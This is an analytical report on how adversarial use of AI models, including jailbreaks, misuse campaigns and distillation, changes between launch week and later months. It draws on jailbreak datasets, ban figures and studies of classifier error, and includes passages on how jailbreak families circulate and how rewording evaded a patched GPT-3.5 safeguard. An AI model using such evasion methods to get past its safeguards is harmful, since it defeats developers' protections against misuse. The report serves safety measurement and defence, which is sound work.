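# How adversarial use of an AI model changes between launch week and steady use

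## What adversarial traffic is and how to measure it

Most people use an AI model for ordinary work, but some try to make it do what the company that released it wants to prevent. They ask for malware or weapons advice, or disguise a forbidden question as a harmless one to see whether the model answers. These requests are adversarial traffic, whatever the user's motive, and they start almost as soon as a model is released. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), an interview study of people who attack language models, reports that in late 2022, when chatbots first reached a mass audience, users exposed failures within hours of each major release.

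A developer whose model has had a bad first week needs to know what to expect in month six. Many of the people behind that week's adversarial traffic may have been merely curious and may soon lose interest, or people with serious plans may not have started yet. Launch week is the first seven days after a model or feature opens to a given group of users. Steady use is the later period in which adversarial traffic no longer changes mainly because the model is new, though it may still rise or fall for other reasons.

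Adversarial traffic can be divided by motive into boundary-probing and misuse. In boundary-probing, people make adversarial requests to see what the model will do, with no plan to use the output for harm. In misuse, they use the model to pursue real harm. Either may involve a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and jailbreaks vary enormously in how much they unlock. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests the company was blocking out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

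Misuse doesn't require a jailbreak. The accounts behind one influence operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, extract usernames, format data for worksheets and write code to automate logins. These requests count as adversarial traffic because OpenAI tries to prevent its models from helping such operations, but any office might make the same requests, and nobody could identify the adversarial ones by reading them one at a time. Every measured figure for adversarial traffic therefore misses some misuse that looks like clerical work and includes a lot of probing by people who would never hurt anyone.

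### Who sends it

Inie and her co-authors interviewed 28 of the probers in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. Their job titles ranged from distinguished engineer to "inventory at a weed farm". Most attacked models for fun. Many also did it out of curiosity, or because they worried about what would happen if nobody tested the systems in public. Some did it for a living, and many mentioned the social credit they got for a good screenshot. Outside the professional teams, an attack usually took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon.

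This is good evidence about why people probe but poor evidence about their share of the traffic. Someone planning fraud has little reason to post the method on Twitter, and even less to discuss it in an interview. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were unlikely to disclose anything illegal.

Journalists send much the same prompts as the hobbyists, but work to a deadline. Researchers also send such prompts, some unpaid and some for a bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 into a standing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. GPT-5.5 was to drop out of scope after July 27, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only target. A change like that can move highly skilled adversarial traffic from one model to another on a date unrelated to public interest in either. Unless the developer tags the researchers'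 accounts, their sessions also look like those of would-be poisoners.

Committed misusers are harder to see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, surveillance and scams. The cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit copying, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos class, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). This is weak evidence that serious misusers don't rush to the newest model, because Claude Fable 5 opened to the public only in June, which left less than three months for cases to appear, and the report includes only what Anthropic caught. One company's records may also miss parts of an operation, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious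 uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work.

Automated accounts can produce more adversarial traffic than everyone else. One use for them is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AI companies often forbid competitors to do this with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI laboratories working through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. Many of the prompts would have seemed innocent on their own, but they were detectable as a pattern because near-identical requests arrived tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts. A campaign of this size can far exceed the activity of all the platform's hobbyists if a developer counts exchanges, but would barely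 show up if the developer counted people.

### Share, count, success and harm

"Adversarial use is up" can mean at least four things. The adversarial count is the number of adversarial sessions, and the adversarial share is that count divided by all sessions in the same period. The third is the rate at which attempts succeed, and the fourth is the harm that follows a success.

The share and the number of adversarial sessions can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has 2 million sessions in launch week, and 1% of them, or 20,000, are adversarial. Six months later it has 20 million sessions a week, and 0.2% of them, or 40,000, are adversarial. The number has doubled even though the share has fallen to a fifth of what it was. The lower rows of the table extend this example, and all the numbers in the table are made up.

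| | Launch week | One week, six months later |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 2 million | 20 million |
| Adversarial share | 1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial count | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Success rate per adversarial session | 1% | 0.25% |
| Successful sessions | 200 | 100 |
| Successes by users who plan real harm | 2 | 10 |

An engineer who had spent six months patching jailbreaks could correctly say that the number of successes had halved, and an investigator who cares about victims could correctly conclude from the last row that things had got five times worse.

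Published figures usually supply one of these quantities without the others. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the July update. The number of bans rose nearly eightfold, but without the total number of accounts, we can't tell whether the share of accounts banned also rose. The count includes bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't measure misuse alone. Some bans were also mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

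Success rates depend on how many tries each user gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined published comparisons of jailbreaking methods and found one that set a single try of an existing method against the best of 392 tries of a new one. If each try against a model has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. In an experiment on Llama 2, an older Meta model, they resubmitted 160 supposedly harmful prompts, unchanged, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. Success rates counted per session and per user goal would therefore differ widely for the same week, and the gap would grow with users' persistence.

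Measuring adversarial traffic also requires deciding what counts as a successful attack. Many of those 160 prompts asked for nothing forbidden (one wanted tips for using adult dating apps), so an answer to them was little evidence of success. The automated judges that score answers also make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of answers from each. Because the judge overcounts failures in one system and undercounts them in the other, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Hackers and developers can also disagree publicly about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

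The harm from a jailbreak depends on what the attacker could have done without it. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic uses the term capability gain for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Jailbreaking a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a dangerous capability. The same jailbreak result scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The harm per successful jailbreak can therefore fall between launch week and month six as other tools catch up, even if the model doesn't change.

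Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, put the pieces into one formula for expected damage:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts at some large-scale harm, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t hours of work. The integral averages that chance over all attackers. Safeguards lower the risk by making attackers spend time evading them, so attackers take longer to reach any given chance of success and more of them give up first. The risk that the AI model adds is R with the model available minus R without it.

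In this formula, an "attempt" means that a novice has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so 40,000 adversarial sessions might contain no attempts, or a few hundred of them might belong to a single one. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts arrive evenly through the year. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and this one is doubtful for the period just after a release. They also note that the formula's terms are linked, because harmless probers may find jailbreaks and share them, which raises p(t) for people who mean harm.

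### How safety classifiers count, and miscount

A developer must recognize adversarial sessions before it can count them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists automated detection, user reports and human review among the company's methods, but gives no rates. Safety classifiers, separate systems that flag or block requests or answers they classify as harmful, do much of the automated work. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it misses. Making a given classifier stricter lowers its false negative rate but raises its false positive rate. Better training can improve this tradeoff. The early prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused far too many harmless requests, while an updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%.

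Developers sometimes choose a high false positive rate on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic retrained the classifier in August and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Raw flags that summer would therefore have fallen for biology and risen for cybersecurity even if no user had changed behavior. A flag rate needs correcting for both false positives and false negatives before it can be used to estimate the adversarial share of traffic.

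### Which clock restarts

"Launch" covers four different events, and month six means something different after each.

A new product has no past traffic to use as a baseline. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, its users and attackers were both new to it, and OpenAI had no traffic from a similar public chatbot for comparison. Total sessions may also grow so fast that the adversarial share changes from day to day even if the number of adversarial sessions stays the same.

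When a new model launches in an existing product, users already have accounts and habits, and the new model's traffic can be compared with the previous model's. But attackers start searching again for holes in the safeguards, and those with running operations can switch to the new model very quickly. Anthropic found that MiniMax, one of the three laboratories in the distillation case, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release.

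When a product gains a new feature, the launch period starts again for whatever the product could not do before. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent this way in July 2025. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the company invited researchers to find one prompt that would get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, with the agent as the only model in scope. Months of little adversarial use in ordinary chat would have given little reassurance about a system that also acts on the user's behalf.

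A model can have several launch weeks, because each is specific to a group of users. Fable 5 had one in June and arguably another in July, after a US government order led Anthropic to take it offline. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, opened in June to only a few trusted partners. Their first week would be a poor guide to the public's.

Downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, are an exception because people can run the model on their own machines. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could retrain the company's open models to remove refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. The developer can't patch a jailbreak in copies that people already hold, so a method that works in launch week will still work on those copies in month six. The developer also has no logs of what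 people do on their own hardware, so it can't directly observe the share or the count in either period.

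## What published data show about adversarial use over time

The most useful evidence would be the share of use that was adversarial in each week since a model's release. Neither Meta's publications on its BlenderBot 3 chatbot nor Anthropic's transparency pages give this figure. They give totals for fifteen weeks or six months, so a launch spike could easily go unnoticed. Outside researchers have studied dated records of conversations and jailbreaks, but these either start after the launch or leave out ordinary users.

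### BlenderBot 3's first fifteen weeks

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on August 5, 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. It was a research demo for casual conversation, and an on-screen banner warned that the model had problems. Users had to agree not to deliberately provoke it into making offensive statements.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 227,637 conversations from launch day to November 17 that users had agreed to share. It counted a conversation as adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rule, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. Paid crowdworkers then judged about 13,000 individual messages, with three workers to a message. They rated 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations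 and 0.59% in the others. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages, so at those rates they contained about 62% of its inappropriate ones.

The 26% figure depends heavily on the labeling rule, and Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary". The share rises to 42% if the threshold is 2% of messages instead of 5%, and to 47% if it is 1%. In a chat of fewer than 20 messages, one flagged message is enough for the label under any of these rules. The label also covers people who only insulted the bot, and it can miss someone who asked politely for something forbidden.

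The classifier was also weak on this kind of conversation. On data from the deployment, it scored 51 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false positives and false negatives. A version that Meta retrained on the deployment data scored 98. The comparison somewhat understates the original's accuracy, because it had already blocked the bad replies it could recognize, leaving only those it had missed. Still, a share estimated with this classifier could be much too high or too low.

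The bigger problem for studying change over time is that the paper pools all fifteen weeks. However, Meta's research head Joelle Pineau gave a launch figure in a note dated August 8, which Meta added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She wrote that the demo had already collected 70,000 conversations. If all of these are in the dataset, the first four days supplied 31% of it. The fraction may be lower, because some users may have declined to share their conversations.

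Pooled data like these are consistent with almost any trend in the adversarial share. As an illustration, suppose half of those 70,000 early conversations were adversarial. The published total would then imply a share of 16% in the later weeks. If only 10% of the early conversations were adversarial, the later share would have to be 34%. In the first case, the bot's rate of inappropriate replies would have fallen from about 1.5% to 0.9% after the opening days without any change to the model, because fewer people were provoking it.

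Pineau also wrote in the note that users had marked 0.11% of the bot's messages as inappropriate. The figure over the full fifteen weeks was 0.10%, but this similarity is not evidence that launch week was typical, because the rate of user complaints would have barely changed even if the adversarial share had gone from zero to 100%. Users marked 0.104% of messages as inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.099% in the others, although the crowdworkers found four times as much bad behavior in the adversarial ones. People who are trying to get a chatbot to say something awful have little reason to mark the message as inappropriate when it does.

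A small trial that Meta ran before the release gives better evidence of a launch effect. Meta reached the trial users through advertisements, and Xu and colleagues report much less adversarial conversation among them than after launch. The trial users also triggered the safety classifier less and talked much less about divisive politics. After the launch, people published articles and social media posts about the bot, including some about what Fortune (2022) called "the weekend's controversy" over its offensive answers, and many users wanted to discuss politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive.

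Xu and colleagues give no numbers for the trial, and people who click on an advertisement may differ from those who come because of the news. But the contrast is strong enough that nobody should treat 26% as a property of the model. Xu and colleagues also think the website's design mattered. In LIGHT, a role-playing game with a chatbot, users received a score for playing their character well, and most behaved well.

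Meta later released more than 353,000 BlenderBot conversations, including some from after November 17. On the release page, Xu and colleagues describe the users' feedback and the crowdworkers' ratings but don't mention dates. With a better classifier, an outside researcher could plot the adversarial share by week from launch, but only if each conversation has a timestamp.

### Month by month in WildChat

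WildChat is a public collection of nearly a million timestamped conversations with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Collection began in 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, so researchers can use the data to study steady use but not ChatGPT's launch week.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined WildChat with five other datasets, for a total of 2.2 million conversations. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automated toxicity scores for both the user and the assistant were above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's score was. By this definition, 1.6% of conversations were successful jailbreaks and 3.3% were failed ones. They used only WildChat to study change over time.

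They compared periods using Cliff's delta, which measures how often a value from one group exceeds a value from another. For a message X from one month and a message Y from the month before, both picked at random, it is

δ = P(X more toxic than Y) − P(X less toxic than Y)

A value of 0 means neither month tends to be more toxic. A value of 1 means every message in the later month scores higher for toxicity than every message in the earlier one, and −1 means the reverse. Creo and colleagues treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

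For the assistant's replies, delta was −0.217 in June 2023, which means that, leaving ties aside, a random June reply was less toxic than a random May reply about 61% of the time. Delta then stayed within 0.052 of zero until the final month, so the improvement lasted. Toxicity rose in the final month, but the delta of 0.125 is under the cutoff. For the users' messages, delta averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Creo and colleagues conclude that user toxicity was generally stable while the assistant became safer, which they attribute to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

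Users' toxicity showed no clear long-run trend, and "stable" is a fair description of the average, but individual months varied more than the word suggests. With an average so close to zero, a standard deviation of 0.18 means that at least one month moved by more than the 0.15 cutoff. Toxicity may have jumped around a model update and then dropped back, which the average would not show.

These values also can't be converted into a share of adversarial conversations. Delta compares how toxic the messages were and doesn't count adversarial conversations. Creo and colleagues also drew up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, which heavily overrepresents toxic ones. Toxicity is a rough proxy for jailbreaking, since a polite request for malware would score as harmless, while a request for a short story full of swearing could count as an attack.

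### How long jailbreaks circulate

Jailbreaks posted online are more direct evidence of adversarial use. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from tags users had attached, and reviewed prompts by hand. Three people who independently labeled a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly. The study is therefore good evidence of what people shared, but it does not record how often anyone used a prompt.

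Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (79%) shared only one. Twenty-eight accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. They made up 3.5% of the accounts but may have supplied up to 18% of the prompts. The most active user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted their methods from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models became available.

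Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by how similar their wording was. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families over 42 days before it disappeared. The eleven larger families lasted 208 days on average, with 24 accounts spreading each one across seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on prompts that work. That is plausible, but the method itself produces some of the gap, because a family with many prompts has more chances to include one very early and one very late example. At least three of the large families were still circulating when data collection stopped in December 2023, so they lasted longer than the study could measure.

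New jailbreaks typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some took much longer, including one family that began on Discord and reached websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly. A developer who watched only public forums would have discovered that family months late.

ChatGPT's launch hardly appears in this record. The chatbot opened on November 30, 2022, and Shen and colleagues found fewer than ten jailbreak prompts from December. The oldest large family of these prompts appeared on January 8. Yet Inie and colleagues reported that users were exposing ChatGPT's failures within hours of its launch. The discrepancy is partly due to Shen and colleagues' sources. Their data from the two Reddit forums with the most jailbreaks start only in February 2023, and Twitter, where many early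 users posted screenshots, contributed very little. It may also take a few weeks for one person's lucky trick to become a prompt that strangers can copy. Either way, a count of shared jailbreaks can rise while the number of curious visitors is falling.

Websites where people share jailbreaks can also disappear. Shen and colleagues found no updates to JailbreakChat after May 2023, though *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes it as maintained until 2024. Reddit and Discord had dominated until September 2023, when websites such as FlowGPT began to carry more than 75% of newly shared jailbreaks. Anyone tracking Reddit alone might have concluded that interest was fading when it had partly moved to other sites.

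### When jailbreaks stopped working

Circulation matters less if the jailbreaks no longer work. Shen and colleagues tested whether they still worked on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They took five prompts from each of the eleven large families, combined each prompt with 390 questions on topics OpenAI's policy restricted, and asked every question five times. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. The table gives the share of questions the model answered.

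| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

(The "no jailbreak" column is so high because the restricted topics included legal advice and political campaigning, and the model would often answer those without any trick. For questions about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% without a jailbreak and 52% with one.)

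The jailbreaks worked about as well in June as in March, but most had become far less effective by November. The November version was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak than without one, and it refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognized the jailbreaks themselves.

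That safeguard was easy to get around. Small automatic changes in wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, and three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time with no changes. A developer that kept replaying its old jailbreaks would have seen a very large improvement in November, but a user who reworded one would have noticed much less.

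Meta got a similar result from its launch traffic. Xu and colleagues retrained small versions of BlenderBot using unsafe exchanges from the deployment, then replayed contexts from its most adversarial conversations. The share of safe replies rose from 64% to more than 99%. However, the test scored replies with the updated classifier, and because the conversations were recorded, users couldn't change tactics in response to the retrained models. The result is therefore weak evidence about failures that later users might find, though it is good evidence that a developer can fix the ones early users find.

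The GPT-3.5 tests also make the WildChat result harder to explain. Creo and colleagues attributed the June 2023 drop in toxicity to model updates, but the June version of GPT-3.5 resisted these jailbreaks hardly better than the March version. Jailbreak success fell sharply with the November version, but WildChat's toxicity scores show no comparable drop, though its chatbots may not have moved to that version. The June change might be due to GPT-4, to updates that made the models less crude without making them much harder to jailbreak, or to a change in who was using WildChat.

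A jailbreak can succeed without producing toxic text. When Shen and colleagues scored the answers for toxicity, the highest rate for any family of jailbreaks was a little over 22%, and the rate for the oldest and most widely shared family was only 0.01%. Most of the successful jailbreaks in this test produced civil answers, which Creo and colleagues' method would not have counted as jailbreaks.

The findings also seem to conflict on whether attacks become more elaborate. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts, and that they were longest in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Creo and colleagues found that users' messages became no more complex over time. Both could be right, since Shen's group studied prompts that enthusiasts had polished for others to copy,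 while Creo's studied messages from a much broader set of users.

All of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, and most of it comes from models that are primitive by today's standards. The lifetimes of 42 and 208 days that Shen and colleagues reported shouldn't be used as forecasts for a 2026 model that has separate safety classifiers and a developer patching it every few weeks. The stepwise drop is more likely to hold for newer models, because it follows from how developers ship fixes.

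### Counts of banned accounts

Developers' enforcement totals are much more recent, but they are a poor guide to timing. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025 update). The count fell by more than a third, then doubled in late 2025 and rose nearly eightfold in early 2026.

These ban figures are not a reliable measure of how adversarial use changed. The two older pages describe bans for breaches of Anthropic's usage policy, while the January 2026 page adds breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so some of the first increase may come from a broader definition. The description didn't change again before the jump to 11.4 million, but the company's detection may have. According to Anthropic, users who appealed won about 4% of the time in late 2024 and about 11%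 in early 2026. More of the later bans may have been mistakes, or the company may have become more willing to reverse them.

A six-month total couldn't show a launch curve even if it were perfectly consistent. A developer that bans 250,000 accounts in the week after a launch and 50,000 in each of the other 25 weeks would publish a total of 1.5 million, the same as a developer that bans about 57,700 every week. Anthropic's Fable 5 opened to the public in June 2026, so its launch week is in the same total as five months of bans from before the public could use it.

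Ban counts also don't show when misuse happened or how many operations were behind it. A ban is recorded when the developer acts, which can be weeks after the misuse. One operation can use thousands of accounts, and the three laboratories in Anthropic's distillation case used roughly 24,000 in total. If the developer bans a network like that in one day, bans will spike even though adversarial traffic that day may be ordinary.

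According to goargulaainews (2026), a site that summarizes AI news, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for misusing its models in cyber operations. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. About two thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to help move from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

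This is a secondhand account of a selected group. If Anthropic had become better at finding capable attackers, or had spent more of its time looking for them, the share would have risen without any change in the attackers. Still, the account gives some reason not to assume that whoever remains after the launch crowd leaves will be harmless.

### Decay and persistence

The decline with the strongest evidence is in how often particular jailbreaks succeed. They keep working until the developer responds, and then many fail at once. How soon that happens depends more on the developer's release schedule than on how new the model is, so these studies don't give a rate of decline that applies to other models.

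Evidence about individual users is more limited. A large majority of those who shared jailbreaks did so only once. This is only weak evidence that people lose interest after launch, because the single posts were spread over a year and some of those who stopped posting may have carried on in private. The 28 accounts that kept sharing for more than 100 days, the busiest of which moved on to newer models, are better evidence that some adversarial use will continue after the launch period. The toxicity of user messages in WildChat also supports this, since it showed no clear downward trend months after ChatGPT's launch.

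None of these datasets shows whether the adversarial share falls after launch week, or by how much. Judging by Meta's quiet advertising trial, a temporary surge of probing is quite likely after a well-publicized release. Developers could measure the size and length of such a surge from their own logs. Until one of them publishes weekly data from those logs, someone planning for month six should use a wide range of assumptions.

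## Why launch week can overstate later risk

Without weekly figures, the only grounds for expecting a decline are the mechanisms that might cause one. Curious people may try a new model's limits and move on, and journalists may stop covering its failures once it is no longer new. The developer also fixes what the first attackers find and bans some of them, and the rest have to search harder for the next weakness. Any of these could make launch week look worse than the sixth month, but some would leave the later period just as dangerous.

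### Curiosity wears off

Companies that run websites have measured how quickly people tire of something new, because it distorts their experiments. In an online controlled experiment, a company shows a change to a random group of users while a control group keeps the old version. Some changes have a novelty effect, which means they get extra clicks mainly because they are new, and the gain shrinks as the experiment goes on.

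*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two cases from Microsoft. In one, the msn.com home page replaced its Outlook.com button with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the new button and 27% on the one next to it, but the new button's gain shrank rapidly from day to day. In the other, about 300,000 people saw a special page about new features when they first opened an updated application, while a similar number saw the regular page. Over the first three days, the first group viewed the regular page 5.07% less than the second. By the third week, the gap was 1.23% and no longer statistically significant.

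Neither case models curiosity well. The second effect was almost certain to fade because the special page appeared only once. In the first, Sadeghi and colleagues believe people clicked because they were confused and expected the button to open Outlook.com, as it always had. But a model launch also confuses people. If the model refuses a harmless biology question, the user might rephrase it four times, and a safety classifier might flag all five attempts. Part of a launch-week surge could come from ordinary users who haven't yet learned what the model will answer.

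To isolate the effect of growing used to a change, Sadeghi and colleagues compare how the two groups move over time:

δ = (T<sub>t</sub> − T<sub>1</sub>) − (C<sub>t</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>)

Here T is the average for users who got the change and C is the average for the control group, each measured in the first period and in a later period t. Subtracting the shift in C removes anything that affected both groups, such as a weekend. A developer that gives a new model to all its users at once has no control group, but it can compare users by how long they have had access. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), a study from LinkedIn, explains that daily totals aren't enough because they mix newcomers with people who have seen the change many times, and the novelty effect is the difference between those two groups.

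Suppose that 2% of sessions are adversarial among people in their first week with a model, and 0.5% among everyone else. In launch week everyone is new, so the adversarial share is 2%. When newcomers make up only 10% of sessions, the share falls to 0.65%. If an advertising campaign then raises newcomers to half of all sessions, the share rises to 1.25%, even though the rate within each group has not changed.

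Comparing launch week with later use can mislead because the people who keep coming back are the most loyal users, as Sadeghi and colleagues point out. These users may never have been inclined to probe the model. To learn whether individuals lose interest in probing, a developer has to follow the same accounts from their first week onward.

The LinkedIn study lists big changes that users explore in the first days as among the most prone to novelty effects, and a new AI model fits that description. The study's timing probably doesn't apply to adversarial use, because a hobbyist may stay interested in a jailbreak for much longer than users stay interested in a new button. More direct evidence comes from Meta's quiet trial of BlenderBot 3 and from the large majority of accounts that shared only one jailbreak. Novelty would be a poor explanation if accounts from launch week showed just as much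 adversarial use in their second month, or if adversarial use dropped among old and new accounts on the same day, which would suggest a patch.

### Attention moves on

A minor failure can make headlines in a model's first week because the model is news. If the same failure happens in month six and goes unreported, the model will look better in the public record even though it hasn't improved.

People who monitor drug safety have argued about a similar problem for decades. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber examined British reports of side effects from seven anti-inflammatory drugs. Reports peaked around the end of the second year after approval and then declined, a pattern now called the Weber effect. Weber wrote that only reports of mild or trivial reactions had declined, while doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. Later summaries often omit this important detail, as Hoffman,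 Dimbil and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration*. British guidelines also told doctors to pay special attention to side effects during a drug's first two years, which could explain much of the peak.

Studies of later US reports mostly did not find the Weber effect. Hoffman and colleagues counted 334,984 reports for 62 drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for three quarters and then stayed roughly level for the next three years. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year had a significant one. *Adverse event reporting with selective serotonin-reuptake inhibitors* (Hartnell and colleagues, 2003) found the effect for the antidepressant fluvoxamine but not for fluoxetine, paroxetine or sertraline. Reports about fluoxetine peaked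 in year 3 and again in years 10 and 12. In Europe, *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy.

So there is no dependable two-year peak, and no schedule that an AI developer could use. Attention may still fade, though. Hoffman and colleagues had no figures for how many people took each drug, and if a drug's use is growing, a steady number of reports means fewer reports per patient. In *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017) estimated sales for seven cancer drugs by dividing revenue by a published price. In the second year, reports rose for all seven drugs, but reports per thousand units sold fell for five of them. Doctors may have become less likely to report problems, or they may have learned to use the drugs more safely.

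Iguratimod, an arthritis drug, is a useful comparison because researchers collected data on all its patients instead of relying on doctors to volunteer reports. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* reports that side effects were most frequent right after launch and then gradually declined, with a significant drop after the manufacturer introduced new precautions. The number of patients on the drug did not explain the change. The rate was already falling slowly before the precautions, so they may not account for all of the drop. Still, fading attention is a less likely explanation here than it would be for voluntary reports.

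Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage, so attention probably matters even more for them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of incidents mixes together three factors:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that someone records the harm

If that last chance fell from 10% to 2%, the number of recorded incidents would fall by 80% even though the harm stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues think novel and dramatic incidents are the most likely to enter a database, such as a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one contributor to the AI Incident Database said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones were no longer interesting or when they ran out of time.

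*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same database with a much more complete record, the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars on public roads. The correlation between monthly counts of those reports and of self-driving incidents in the database was 0.123. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to 0.199 at best. The comparison is slightly unfair because the database also covers incidents outside California, but a correlation this low makes the database a poor gauge of how often things go wrong.

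None of this shows that reports of AI incidents cluster around launches. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI systems become routine, which is plausible but untested. A developer could test this by comparing public reports with its own logs. If declining attention explains a drop in reports, adversarial sessions in the logs should stay level while reports fall, and trivial failures should drop out of the news before serious ones. If coverage of serious incidents fell just as fast, something else would have to explain the drop.

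### Repairs and bans

The evidence for repair is better, because researchers have watched jailbreaks stop working, as Shen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. A patch directly lowers the success rate, but it may temporarily raise the number of attempts, since someone whose favorite jailbreak has just failed may try many variations of it.

Bans reduce the number of attempts. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company has sorted requests by risk since it introduced GPT-5. An organization that builds products on OpenAI's models gets an error and a warning email if it repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to the model. If a product labels each user with an identifier, OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organization. It currently does this for suspicious activity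 in biology and chemistry.

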